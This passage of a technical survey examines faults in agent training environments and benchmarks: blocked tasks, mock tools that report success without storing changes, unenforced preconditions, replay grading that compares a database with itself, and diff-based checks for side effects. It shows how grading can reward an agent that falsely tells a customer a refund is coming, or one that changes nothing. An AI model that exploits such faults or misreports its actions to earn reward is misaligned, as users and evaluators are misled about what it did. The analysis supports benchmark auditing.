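All the figures in the table are assessments by two judge models. Their bug counts for AWM differ considerably, but both show about four times as many blocked tasks in EnvScaler as in AWM. Song and colleagues reported much better quality for their own EnvScaler environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two judges, gave them average scores above 8.5, apparently out of ten, for matching their descriptions, working correctly and handling bad input. Both results could be right, because those scores rate the programs, and every existing tool may work while the one a task needs is missing. AWM probably has fewer such gaps because it derives its tables and tools from the tasks.

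Blocked tasks are harmful because they can make training penalise correct behaviour. Suppose the refund tool crashes whenever an order has more than one line. An agent finds Ana's order, calls the tool correctly, gets an error and tells her that the refund failed, but receives a reward of 0. If every rollout in the group does the same, training only wastes computing time.

The signal becomes wrong when one rollout scores slightly higher than the others. AWM gives 0.1 for partial completion and uses groups of 16. Suppose one agent marks the order as returned, tells Ana that her money is on its way, and receives 0.1, while the 15 honest agents receive 0. The mean reward is 0.1/16 = 0.00625 and the standard deviation is 0.1 × √15/16 ≈ 0.0242. The first rollout gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.00625)/0.0242 ≈ +3.87, and the honest ones get −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size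 of the reward, so a false promise rewarded with 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as a lone complete success rewarded with 1.

A bug that appears only with certain inputs also teaches the model to avoid inputs that would work in a real shop, because rollouts that trigger the bug fail while others succeed. AWM's judge can label an episode as an environment error, but an episode with that label gets a reward of 0, which is still less than a successful rollout gets. Cai and colleagues address a similar problem, mistakes by the simulated customer, by instead excluding a rollout from the calculation when a judge model finds such a mistake.

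Blocked tasks can also be mistaken for difficult ones. Depending on the model, 24% to 28% of the tasks in AWM's training runs were never completed successfully, and Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If blocked tasks were as common in training as in the inspected sample, they would account for roughly half of the tasks that were never completed.

### Results on outside benchmarks

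To see whether skills learned in generated services carry over, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks from 526 of their environments. They then tested the models on BFCLv3, MCP-Universe and a corrected version of τ²-bench. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and MCP-Universe uses real services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. For comparison, they also tested two other sets of models. The first was released with EnvScaler and has no 14-billion-parameter version. The second was trained on the AWM tasks, but with GPT-5 making up each tool's reply. Scores are percentages.

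| Benchmark | Parameters | Before training | AWM | EnvScaler | Simulated tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| | 8 billion | 53.8 | 65.9 | 36.8 | 52.5 |
| | 14 billion | 61.3 | 70.2 | – | 67.7 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 22.6 | 29.0 | 13.7 |
| | 8 billion | 26.4 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| | 14 billion | 36.7 | 39.0 | – | 31.4 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
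| | 8 billion | 6.7 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| | 14 billion | 8.4 | 12.3 | – | 10.6 |

AWM improved all nine scores, but its gains on BFCLv3 came mostly from single requests. On BFCLv3 tasks with several turns, which are closer to customer service, the 8-billion-parameter model rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%, matching EnvScaler, and the smallest model got slightly worse. On MCP-Universe, the 8-billion-parameter model completed only eight more of the 179 tasks.

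EnvScaler beat AWM on τ²-bench by about six points at both model sizes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks EnvScaler started from overlap with the benchmark. Another likely reason is that EnvScaler's training included conversations with a simulated user, which τ²-bench requires and AWM left out. On BFCLv3's hallucination tests, EnvScaler scored 90.3% and AWM 70.8% at 8 billion parameters. AWM's training had lowered its score from 76.4%, probably because it penalised replies that omitted an expected tool call, which discourages refusals.

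EnvScaler's poor overall result on BFCLv3 may be partly due to the test format. Every model had to access the tools through two general commands, one to list them and one to call them, and the AWM models had been trained in exactly this format.

Simulated tools are easy to produce in large numbers because nobody has to write working code. *SynthTools* (2025) offers 73,883 of them in 6,800 environments. But every call needs a language model, which is slow and can give contradictory replies. AWM scored higher than simulation in every row of the table, although simulation scored higher in some subcategories. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, for instance, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% when trained with simulated tools and 23.5% when trained with AWM.

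DeepSeek's experiments also support transfer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that reinforcement learning on its generated tasks alone substantially improved a model on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and a third tool-use benchmark, while training on only coding and search did not. AutoForge reports a larger effect. Its 30-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% in τ²-bench's telecom domain, compared with 26.3% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. However, AutoForge counts τ²-bench as in-domain for its training, so this result is weaker evidence that the skills carry over to unfamiliar services.

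The gains from AWM and EnvScaler almost disappear on harder tests. Dong and colleagues used seven newer benchmarks with long tasks, on which the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averages 7.2. The AWM version averages 7.8, the EnvScaler version 8.4 and the ToolSpace version 19.6. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, AWM and EnvScaler both score 0 and ToolSpace scores 32.3. Part of ToolSpace's advantage must come from training its models to imitate Kimi K3, a much larger model. But imitation can't explain all of it, because the largest ToolSpace model averages 56.6, higher than Kimi K3's 49.7.

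### The number of environments

Training on too few services can harm a model. After training on 10 AWM environments, the 4-billion-parameter model was much worse than before, probably because it adapted too closely to them. It improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526. In EnvScaler's experiments, where models imitated successful attempts, the first 20 environments brought the largest gain and later ones added less. Imitating a competent teacher may protect a model from the damage that trial and error in a few environments can cause.

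The training environments don't have to resemble the test. Song and colleagues split their environments in half by similarity to the services in BFCLv3 and trained a model on each half. The two models scored almost the same.

ToolSpace's results suggest that variety can matter more than the amount of data. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 8.2 on AutomationBench before training. Training on data from a sixteenth of the environments, about 50, raised the score only to 9.2, whereas a sixteenth of the full dataset raised it to 25.2. Data from an eighth of the environments raised it to 33.8. In the banking domain of τ³-Bench, the largest rise, from 19.6 to 34.0, came only when training used all 804 environments. Dong and colleagues relate this slower progress to the narrow set of banking tools the domain requires.

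## Whether the mock tools do what they say

A mock tool can deviate from its description without producing an error, for example by confirming a refund that it never recorded. State checks depend on tools working as described. When they don't, an agent may fail a task despite making the right call, or earn the reward through a call that a real service would have refused.

### The description as a contract

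Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, treat a tool's description as a contract and test the code against it. One example is the tool that adds data to a customer's phone line in the telecom domain of τ²-bench. The preconditions in its description are that the line is active and belongs to the customer. If either is false, the call should return an error and change nothing. The tool's effects are to add the data to the line and a charge to the bill. The contract also includes a frame, a guarantee that nothing else in the database changes. The description didn't include this guarantee, so the researchers added it.

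To test the first precondition, their program started a fresh copy of the environment and saved the database before and after one call. The call requested 40 gigabytes for customer C1003's line L1009, which was suspended, so it should have failed. Instead, the line gained 40 gigabytes, an $80 charge appeared on a new draft bill, and the reply confirmed success. The status check is commented out in the file, so it never runs.

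The audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change data, from four published benchmarks. Nineteen came from τ²-bench and seven from AgentDojo, which tests the security of tool-using agents. Five came from MM-ToolSandbox, where agents work with images as well as text, and three from MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. The researchers used a fixed version of each benchmark's code so that anyone can check a finding against the same lines.

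A program can check a mock tool for six classes of defect, each defined by a rule that applies to the call's arguments, the reply, and the database before and after the call.

| Class | Rule | Case | Seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The reply reports success, but the promised change is absent | MedAgentBench confirms a medical order and stores nothing | Published benchmark |
| Unenforced precondition | A required condition is false, but the call returns no error or changes data anyway | τ²-bench adds data to a suspended phone line | Published benchmark |
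| Ignored argument | Different values of an argument that should matter leave the same database | AgentDojo's car rental tool doesn't store the end time | Published benchmark |
| Partial effect | One promised change happens and another doesn't | τ²-bench cancels a flight reservation without releasing the seats | Published benchmark |
| Broken invariant | A series of permitted calls leaves records that break a rule of the environment | A shop's tools for cancelling an order and for scheduling a shipment leave a cancelled order with a shipment | Injected faults only |
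| Incomplete reset | After a reset, the database differs from the initial state | Ana's refund is still in the payments table when the next rollout begins | Injected faults only |

The last two cases are hypothetical and use the five-table shop. The audit found neither class of fault in a published benchmark and covered them only with examples the researchers planted.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes 5,018 generated environments with about 51 tools each, notes that tools can pass their individual tests and still produce an invalid database together. An incomplete reset would be especially harmful in training, where many agents attempt the same task. If Ana's refund and the "returned" status of her order remain after the reset, the next agent can earn the reward by doing nothing, while an agent that issues the refund again pays her twice and fails.

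A single call can involve both an ignored argument and a phantom effect. AgentDojo's tool for editing a scheduled payment ignores a request to stop the payment from recurring, because the code acts on the recurrence argument only when its value is "true". The tool still replies that it has updated the payment, which is a phantom effect if the agent requested no other change.

### How much the audit found

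Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed eight faults, seven in tools and one in a grader. They can't estimate how common such faults are across the four benchmarks, because they included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench after learning of defects in them. AgentDojo is the only benchmark where they went on to examine every tool that changes data, and at least 5 of those 25 tools don't match their descriptions. One of the five is a calendar tool that nobody had suspected. Its description says a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tool only changes the event's status, and both tools that list events still return it.

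The true number could be higher, because the checking program misses most faults. The researchers found seven of the eight original faults by reading the code, and used the program mainly to confirm them. When they planted 51 faults in real tools, the program caught 11 and missed 33. The other seven tests crashed or gave no verdict. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the fault, but no test call revealed a difference in the tool's behaviour.

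The audit also left out tools that only read data, although a wrong description of one of these can mislead an agent too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about τ-bench, in which a tool that searches for one-stop flights was described as searching for direct flights. An agent that relied on this description could book the wrong flight, and the state check would count the booking as the agent's mistake.

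Some developers of generated environments already test tools in a similar way. In *CrossEnv*, every lookup must return correct information and leave the data unchanged, and later queries must confirm every write. Some evidence suggests that such checking helps training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-generated web environments had a working solution of limited length, and that agents learned better in verified environments. The verification covered whole environments, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing tools.

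### Medical orders that never reach the record

In *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an agent works with the records of 100 patients through FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health records. Half of the 300 tasks involve an action, such as documenting a blood pressure reading or ordering a test. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, so to avoid restarting it for every task, the benchmark sends it only the agent's lookups. When the agent submits an order, the software checks that the text is valid JSON and replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but it doesn't store the order.

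The paper explains this shortcut, but the agent's instructions don't. An agent that placed an order and then looked it up wouldn't find it, and might reasonably place it again.

The grader doesn't check the records for the order either. It takes the agent's requests from the conversation, counts only those that received the success message, and checks their contents. For 60 of the 150 action tasks, it uses only the conversation. For the other 90, it also reads the patient's stored records, for example to check whether a test result called for an order, but it still grades the order itself from the conversation. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this an ungrounded oracle. It is the only fault they found in a grader, so it is outside the six classes.

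Jiang and colleagues reported success rates of 0% to 71.33% on action tasks for 12 models. These rates measure how often a model wrote a correct order. They don't come from a state check, because no order changed a patient's record. Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, therefore treats the orders as proposals. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues confirmed in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) that the server doesn't store the orders. Over 1,000 runs, their agents submitted 189 requests for services such as tests and referrals, and the server still held none afterwards.

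Other benchmarks avoid the problem. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives each task its own record server, and its tools for placing orders return the record they just created. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) separates attempts from results when scoring, so a rejected tool request counts as evidence that the agent tried the action, but not that the data changed.

### Why the missing seats don't affect the score

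When a customer cancels a flight in τ²-bench, the airline tool doesn't make the seats available again. The developers knew this, because the code writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that the agent never receives. After a test cancellation, the flight had no free seats with the original tool and three with a repaired one.

All 50 airline tasks compare the entire database, including the seat counts, with the reference end state. This comparison can't detect the fault in the cancellation tool, because the reference actions run on the same tool. If an agent makes the same cancellation from the same initial state, its database will match the reference whatever the tool does, provided the tool does the same thing each time.

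Bellibatlu and colleagues tried to expose the fault by adding a new booking and its cancellation to six reference solutions. All six failed with both the faulty and the repaired tool, because the extra booking itself made the end state differ from the reference. The missing seats would matter in a task where the customer cancels and then rebooks on the same full flight, but the reference actions would also fail in that task, so its author would probably notice. The loss doesn't build up across episodes, because the environment resets the database for each one.

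### 1,120 refuels of a suspended line

The refuel fault is easier to expose because Sierra's functions for the telecom domain test particular conditions in the end state, such as whether a phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases. A language model wrote the first version of the tools and their unit tests, and the developers corrected the code by hand until the tests passed. The published refuel tool still lacks its status check.

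Sierra generated 2,285 telecom tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. In 1,120 of the 2,285, the reference solution refuels a line. Bellibatlu and colleagues took these 1,120 solutions and inserted a call that suspends the line just before the refuel. In a second version, they also inserted a call that reactivates it afterwards. They ran each sequence with the published tool and with a repaired tool that refuses to refuel a suspended line.

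| Sequence | Rewarded with the published tool | Rewarded with the repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend, refuel | 312 of 1,120 | 0 |
| Suspend, refuel, reactivate | 1,120 of 1,120 | 0 |

In the first version, the phone line was still suspended at the end, so 808 sequences failed checks unrelated to the refuel. Reactivating the line fixed this, and the grader then rewarded every refuel that the tool should have refused.

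The failures with the repaired tool make sense, because a fixed sequence of calls can't adapt when the tool returns an error, so the customer ends up without the extra data. A live agent would see the error and could reactivate the line before trying again. The grading error is in rewarding the run with the published tool, which charges the customer for data on an inactive line. An agent trained with this tool would get the same reward whether or not it checked the line's status.

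The researchers built the 1,120 sequences themselves, so that number doesn't measure how often the fault affects a score. None of the original reference solutions refuels an inactive line, and the researchers had no recordings of agents attempting these tasks, so the frequency in practice is unknown. The result does show that the grader can't catch the fault if an agent triggers it in this way.

### When a simplification is harmless

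Every simulated service leaves something out, so the audit needed a way to separate simplifications from defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless if the developers disclose it where the agent can read it, such as in the tool's description, the instructions or the tool's reply. Disclosure in a code comment or in a research paper that the agent never receives doesn't count. Developers can resolve a defect by correcting either the code or the description.

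This rule works for judging whether a score reflects the agent's behaviour, since an agent can't plan around a shortcut it doesn't know about. It seems too lax for MedAgentBench, though. Under the rule, adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the agent that the software doesn't carry out orders would make the missing writes harmless. But a real record server rejects some orders, and the agent would still never receive those rejections.

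*Same Patient, Different Order* demonstrates this with the benchmark's own server. The researchers sent an identical order to two addresses that agents had used, and the server created the order at one and returned an error at the other. In the benchmark, the agent gets the same success message either way. With the extra sentence in its prompt, the agent would know that the order hadn't been stored, but not that it had used the wrong address. The 90-second start-up time doesn't justify hiding the error, because a rejected order leaves nothing to reset.

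The effect on the scores seems limited. None of the 251 passing runs in this experiment, which used two small models, had sent an order to an address that the server would refuse. The problem affects the failed runs, where the agent had no chance to correct the address. It would matter more in training, because a model can't learn to recover from errors it never receives.

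## Computing the correct end state by replaying reference actions

A whole-database match needs a correct end state to compare with the agent's. τ-bench doesn't keep a finished copy for each task. It stores the reference actions and works out the reference end state from them every time it scores an episode. Call the initial state s₀, the reference actions a₁ to aₙ, and the reference end state s*. The reward function then takes five steps:

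1. Compute a hash of the database the agent left behind.
2. Load a fresh copy of s₀.
3. Run a₁ to aₙ on it in order, through the same tool code that the agent used. The result is s*.
4. Compute a hash of s*.
5. Set r_action to 1 if the two hashes are equal and to 0 otherwise.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a longer text. Identical texts always have the same hash and different texts almost never do, so a program can compare two databases with thousands of records by comparing their hashes. If the hashes differ, they don't show which record is wrong.

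*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) traces how the code of two benchmarks computes the correct end state. τ-bench replays the reference actions in the environment where the agent has just worked. τ²-bench builds two new environments, replays the agent's recorded tool calls in one and the reference actions in the other, and compares the results.

Storing actions is more convenient than storing finished databases. The answer key for a task may be a single line, and if the developers correct a price in s₀, the next replay uses the new price. But a defect in a tool changes both databases in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal it, as happened with the unreleased airline seats.

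### The fields that change for Mei Davis

The reference solution for Mei Davis has one action, the return of her water bottle. The replay changes only her order, #W2890441.

| Field | In s₀ | In s* |
|---|---|---|
| Status | delivered | return requested |
| Items to return | none | 2366567022 |
| Payment method for the refund | none | credit_card_1061405 |

The other 999 orders, the 500 users and the 50 products do not change. If an agent also returned the pet bed, the list of items would be different, and if it sent the refund to another payment method, the last field would be different. In either case, the database would not have the same hash as s*.

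### What replay requires

The comparison is fair only if the same actions on the same initial state always produce the same database. Ana's return in the five-table shop would violate this condition if the refund tool gave each refund a random four-digit number and recorded the time from the computer's clock.

| New payment record | Agent's database | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Refund number | R-9037 | R-4821 |
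| Order | 1001 | 1001 |
| Amount | $56 | $56 |
| Time | 20 May, 09:52:41 | 20 May, 10:00:03 |

The agent did exactly what the reference solution does and still scores 0. Either the random refund number or the timestamp alone would make almost every correct return fail. In training, every rollout of this task would score 0. Tasks where the agent should refuse the request would still be scored correctly, because a refusal creates no refund number, so the model would be rewarded for refusing refunds but never for issuing them.

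The usual fix for random numbers is a counter that starts from the same value whenever the environment loads s₀. This makes a single refund reproducible, but the numbers depend on the order of the agent's actions. If a customer wants flights to Boston and Denver, the reference solution might book Boston as 2001 and Denver as 2002. An agent that books Denver first swaps the numbers and fails. A tool could instead derive the number from the record's contents, but then two identical bookings would get the same number.

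*StateForge* handles the problem in the comparison, without changing the tools. If the agent and the replay have each added a record in the same place under different identifiers, the comparison replaces both identifiers with a placeholder. The records match if the rest of their contents agree, and each of the agent's records can match only one in the reference. The rule applies only to new records, so an agent can't pass by changing the wrong order. It doesn't replace identifiers stored in other records, so if order 1001 stored the number of its refund, that field would still differ.

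A fixed clock solves the problem with timestamps. Sierra's airline policy sets the current time to 15:00 on 15 May 2024 throughout the conversation. This also keeps the answer key correct. In one airline example, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy reservation made at 18:00 on 14 May. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the reservation is 21 hours old. If the clock advanced by more than three hours, the agent would have to refuse, but the key would still contain the cancellation.

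The order in which a program writes out the data matters too, because a hash depends on every character. These two lines describe the same order:

```json
{"status": "returned", "total": 56}
{"total": 56, "status": "returned"}
```

Sorting the field names before hashing keeps their order from affecting the hash. Lists are harder to handle because order matters in some, such as the stops on a route, but not in others, such as the items in a product return. *StateForge* ignores order in all lists but counts duplicates, so tasks where order matters must store each item's position as a separate value.

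The reference actions must also run without errors. If a key contains a mistyped item number and the program carries on after the failed call, s* is identical to s₀, and an agent that does nothing earns the reward. *StateForge* tries to repair a failed call and discards the task if it can't. It also excludes tasks whose reference actions leave no net change.

τ²-bench's method has a further requirement, because it replays the agent's calls as well. Those calls need to have the same effect the second time. Chen cites two bug reports in which this went wrong. One concerns tools whose replies depend on the time. The other concerns tools that save a change before reporting an error, or report the error first. Suppose a refund call fails during the conversation because of a passing fault, but works in the replay. A strict replay, which insists on the original replies, can't be completed. A lenient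 one carries on and credits the agent with a refund that the customer never got.

All this makes a replayable service a lot of work to build. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues propose simulating the service with a language model while still judging the agent by the final state. This avoids the work of writing a deterministic service, but loses the guarantee that the same call always has the same effect.

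If a request has two good outcomes, s* can represent only one of them because it is a single database, even when the tools are perfectly reproducible. *StateForge* leaves tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work.

### Reference actions written by people

People decided what the correct actions were for τ-bench, with some help from an agent. Trial conversations exposed ambiguous instructions, and Sierra's researchers could also copy the agent's tool calls from those conversations and edit them into an answer key. They found this easier than writing the key from scratch.

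It also means that the answer key starts out as one agent's solution. If the person editing it misses a mistake, every later agent has to make the same mistake to pass. The finished benchmark did contain errors, whatever their origin. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline domain reports known problems, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the domain's 50 tasks.

### Tasks assembled from small faults

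For the telecom domain of τ²-bench, Sierra replaced hand-written tasks with a program that combines small faults. Each fault, or subtask, comes with three kinds of function. For a phone left in airplane mode, they could be:

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Create the fault | `set_airplane_mode(True)` |
| Solution | Repair it with a tool that the agent or the customer has | `toggle_airplane_mode()` |
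| Assertion | Test whether the phone works | `assert_service_status("connected")` |

The initialisation functions produce s₀, and the solution functions are the reference actions. An initialisation function may change the database in any way, but a solution function has to be a tool that one of the participants can use.

The developers sorted the subtasks into 15 groups, with mutually exclusive or alternative faults in the same group. The program makes a task by picking at most one subtask from each group and joining their functions. With three groups of one, two and three subtasks, there would be 2 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 23 possible tasks, since each group can also contribute nothing and the empty combination doesn't count. The 15 actual groups cover three complaints: no service, no mobile data and trouble with picture messages. They yield the domain's 2,285 tasks, from which Sierra chose the 114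 in the standard test to balance the complaints and the number of subtasks.

Each combination must pass two automatic tests. Every assertion must hold after the initialisation functions and then all the solution functions have run, and the task must remain unsolved until the last solution function has run. For example, if a customer's phone is in airplane mode and has mobile data switched off, turning off airplane mode restores service, but the task remains unsolved because the customer still can't load a web page. If one repair fixed both faults, the program would reject the combination.

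The second test matters because Sierra measures difficulty by the number of subtasks, and a fault that disappears by itself would inflate that number. If the program only runs the steps once, in order, the test would miss a useless step at the beginning, because the task would still be unsolved afterwards. The program would find that step if it left out each step in turn.

The telecom domain scores agents by the assertions alone, so the reference actions only prove that a task is solvable, and the agent can solve it another way. Scoring by assertions also avoids most problems with random numbers and timestamps, because an assertion about phone service doesn't depend on them.

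According to *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the code, each solution function inspects the broken phone and returns the necessary tool calls, labelled for the agent or the customer. If neither of them can repair one of the faults, the correct answer is to transfer the customer to a human, and the check requires the transfer as well as passing assertions. Otherwise, an agent could pass by doing nothing, since the phone is supposed to stay broken.

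### Goals taken from executed workflows

*StateForge* obtains the answer before it writes the question. Its generator first draws a chain of tool calls from a graph of linked tools, much as AutoForge does. It then creates an initial state with the necessary records and runs the chain. The goal of the task is the state diff between the initial state and the result:

Δ = Diff(s₀, s*)

After the program has run, a language model writes the customer's request based on Δ and the record of the run. An agent passes if its changes to s₀ are equivalent to Δ, whichever tools it used. The goal is certainly reachable because the program has already produced these changes with the available tools.

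A goal can be reachable and still not match the request, so *StateForge* compares Δ with the request in both directions. Suppose the executed chain returned Ana's order and also changed her address. If she asked only for the return, Δ contains a change she didn't request, and an agent that did just what she asked would fail. If she also asked for a replacement kettle that the chain never ordered, Δ is missing that order. The generator rejects or rebuilds the task in either case. Changes that Ana didn't mention can stay if the shop's rules make them unavoidable, such as a stock count that rises when goods come back, but not merely because they appeared in the executed run.

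A goal of this kind covers only the differences between the initial and final states. One published example asks the agent to remove an amenity from an Amsterdam hotel's record and then restore it. If the restored entry is the same as the original, these two calls do not change Δ, and an agent that skipped both would score just as well on that part of the task.

The generator produced 1,697 tasks in 544 environments, with an average of 69 tool calls per task. The developers selected successful conversations by exact match with Δ and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, using a graded version of the same comparison. The table shows the average scores on the three domains of τ²-bench, in percent.

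| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 84.4 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| 9 billion parameters | 88.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 |

Most of the smaller model's improvement came from reinforcement learning. Gains on other benchmarks were uneven. The smaller model's score rose from 35.8% to 43.3% on a shopping benchmark with budgets and discounts, but only from 25.3% to 27.3% on BFCL-v3's conversations with several requests.

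The developers also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to imitate conversations from EnvScaler. Its τ²-bench average fell by 15.8 points, whereas *StateForge*'s conversations raised it by 0.9. The two collections differ in too many ways to credit the result to the executed goals. Part of the difference came from the kinds of conversation. The model's average fell to 80.2% when it imitated only conversations where the customer gives the whole request at the start, and recovered to 84.9% when the data also included customers who reveal their wishes in stages.

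AutoForge also executes a workflow to compute the correct end state, s*, but Cai and colleagues take the arguments of the tool calls from a request drafted before the run. A mistake in the draft can therefore change s*, whereas in *StateForge* the request does not affect what the tools do. AutoForge's reward is the same all-or-nothing comparison as τ-bench's database check.

### When scoring changes the database

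Step 2 of the replay replaces the database the agent left with a fresh one, and no later step in τ-bench's code restores the agent's version. When the function finishes, the environment holds the correct end state, whatever the agent did.

The replacement doesn't affect the score that the function returns, because step 1 has already recorded the agent's hash. The agent program supplied with τ-bench uses this score and doesn't read the database again, so the replacement causes no problem there. But Chen's own evaluation software scored every episode again after the conversation ended, when the environment had already scored it once. In this second scoring, step 1 took the hash of s*, the replay produced s* again, and the two hashes matched. As a result, even an agent that changed nothing passed the database check.

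By the time Chen found the fault, it had affected an experiment with 4,320 episodes, covering 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer, two customer languages and three repetitions. Running them again wouldn't have reproduced the same conversations, because the model provider offered neither a usable random seed nor fixed model versions. Chen instead replayed the logged tool calls from each conversation on a clean database. All 33,402 tool replies were identical to the recorded ones, which is strong evidence that the replay recovered the databases the agents had left.

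The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on the communication check, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. A total of 1,244 episodes changed from success to failure, and none changed from failure to success.

Only 11 of the faulty check's 4,194 passes came from a real comparison. The code would have passed the other 4,183 episodes regardless of what the agent did. The 11 were among 137 episodes in which the agent ran out of steps, so the environment hadn't scored them beforehand and their results were correct.

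The fault also changed the ranking of the agents.

| Agent | Success with the fault | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful, but it now trailed by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The top two corrected scores are too close to rank. The fault had raised an agent's score whenever the agent got the database wrong but passed the communication check, so agents that did this more often had more inflated scores. The drop also varied by task, with a median of 19.1 points and more than 40 points on nine of the 30 tasks.

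In training, the same mistake would set r_action to 1 for every rollout that ended normally. The model would learn only to give the required outputs on tasks that have them, and would learn nothing about the database on other tasks.

Other developers had already reported the underlying bug on GitHub and found that the replay adds the reference actions to the environment's log of what the agent did. In a public archive of airline runs, 1,523 of 2,334 records end with some of these reference actions. In 58 records, the log contains all of them although the agent never called a tool. Anyone who trained a model on these logs, or used them to judge an agent's actions, would be relying partly on reference actions instead of the agent's own. Chen avoided this by taking the calls from the agent's message history.

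A proposed patch for τ-bench saves the database before the replay and restores it afterwards. The patch is off by default, doesn't restore the log of actions, and leaves the wrong database in place if the scoring code crashes. τ²-bench replays the actions in a separate environment, so it has nothing to restore.

Scoring the same episode twice would have exposed the fault, provided the episode failed only the database check. Such an episode scores 0 the first time and 1 the second. A correctly solved episode scores 1 both times because the agent's database already matched s*, so a developer who tests the reward function only on reference solutions won't notice the fault.

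## Comparing end states and catching unintended changes

An agent can do what the customer asked and still damage the database, for example by issuing the right refund and then overwriting another customer's address. A database change that the task did not require is a side effect. The kind of state check the environment uses determines whether the agent still gets its reward after a side effect.

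### Three kinds of state check

As before, s₀ is the initial state and s* is the reference end state. The end state that the agent leaves is s.

| Check | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Whole-database match | s is identical to s* in every field of every record |
| Required conditions | Every condition that the task's author wrote about chosen fields is true in s |
| Closed-world diff check | The state diff between s₀ and s contains every change the author required and no others |

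The state diff is the list of records inserted, deleted or altered during the episode. "Closed-world" means any change the author didn't allow counts as an error. τ-bench requires the whole database to match the expected end state in its shop and airline domains, while Sierra's telecom domain uses assertions to check required conditions.

Suppose the five-table shop also has a table of addresses and a table of support tickets, and its policy calls for one ticket per return. Ana returns her kettle and mugs, and the agent leaves this state diff:

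| Change | Called for? |
|---|---|
| Order 1001: status changed from "delivered" to "returned" | Yes |
| New payment record: $56 refund for order 1001 | Yes |
| New ticket 501 about order 1001 | Yes |
| New ticket 502 about order 1001 | No |
| Ben's address: 12 Elm Street changed to 21 Elm Street | No |

The author requires order 1001 to have the status "returned", and a $56 refund for it and a ticket about it to exist. All three conditions are true, so the agent passes this check, but it fails the other two. The table below adds simpler episodes for comparison.

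| Episode | Whole-database match | Required conditions | Closed-world diff check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and one ticket, worded as in the reference | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refund and one ticket, worded differently | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Refund and two tickets | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refund, one ticket, Ben's address changed | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refund, two tickets, Ben's address changed | Fail | Pass | Fail |

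Only the closed-world diff check gives the right verdict in every row. It can accept a differently worded ticket because the author specifies which ticket must appear without fixing its text. Whole-database match amounts to a closed-world diff check in which the author has fixed every field of every change, because two end states reached from the same s₀ are identical exactly when their diffs are identical.

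A task writer who uses required conditions could add a condition that exactly one ticket about order 1001 exists, which would catch the duplicate. Catching the address edit would take a condition about Ben's address, and few people writing a task about Ana's kettle would think to include one.

In training, a check that misses side effects doesn't teach the model to avoid them. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group issue the refund correctly, but three also change Ben's address. If the check tests only the required conditions, all eight score 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. With the closed-world diff check, the five clean rollouts get an advantage of √(3/5) ≈ +0.77 and the other three get −√(5/3) ≈ −1.29.

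### How Agent-Diff checks the diff

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built a benchmark around the closed-world diff check. Its 224 tasks use replicas of four workplace services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes commands that call these replicas, and each run has its own copy of the database.

The software saves every table before and after the run. Database queries find rows that were added or deleted, and matching the two copies by primary key finds rows whose values changed. The result doesn't depend on which calls the agent made or in what order.

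The task's author describes the correct outcome as a list of assertions about the diff. Each assertion gives a type of change (added, deleted or updated), a table, conditions on the fields, and the number of records that must match. For Ana's return, the assertions might be:

```json
[
  {"diff_type": "updated", "entity": "orders",
   "where": {"order_id": 1001, "status": "returned"},
   "expected_count": 1},
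  {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "payments",
   "where": {"order_id": 1001, "refund": 56},
   "expected_count": 1},
  {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "tickets",
   "where": {"order_id": 1001},
   "expected_count": 1}
]
```

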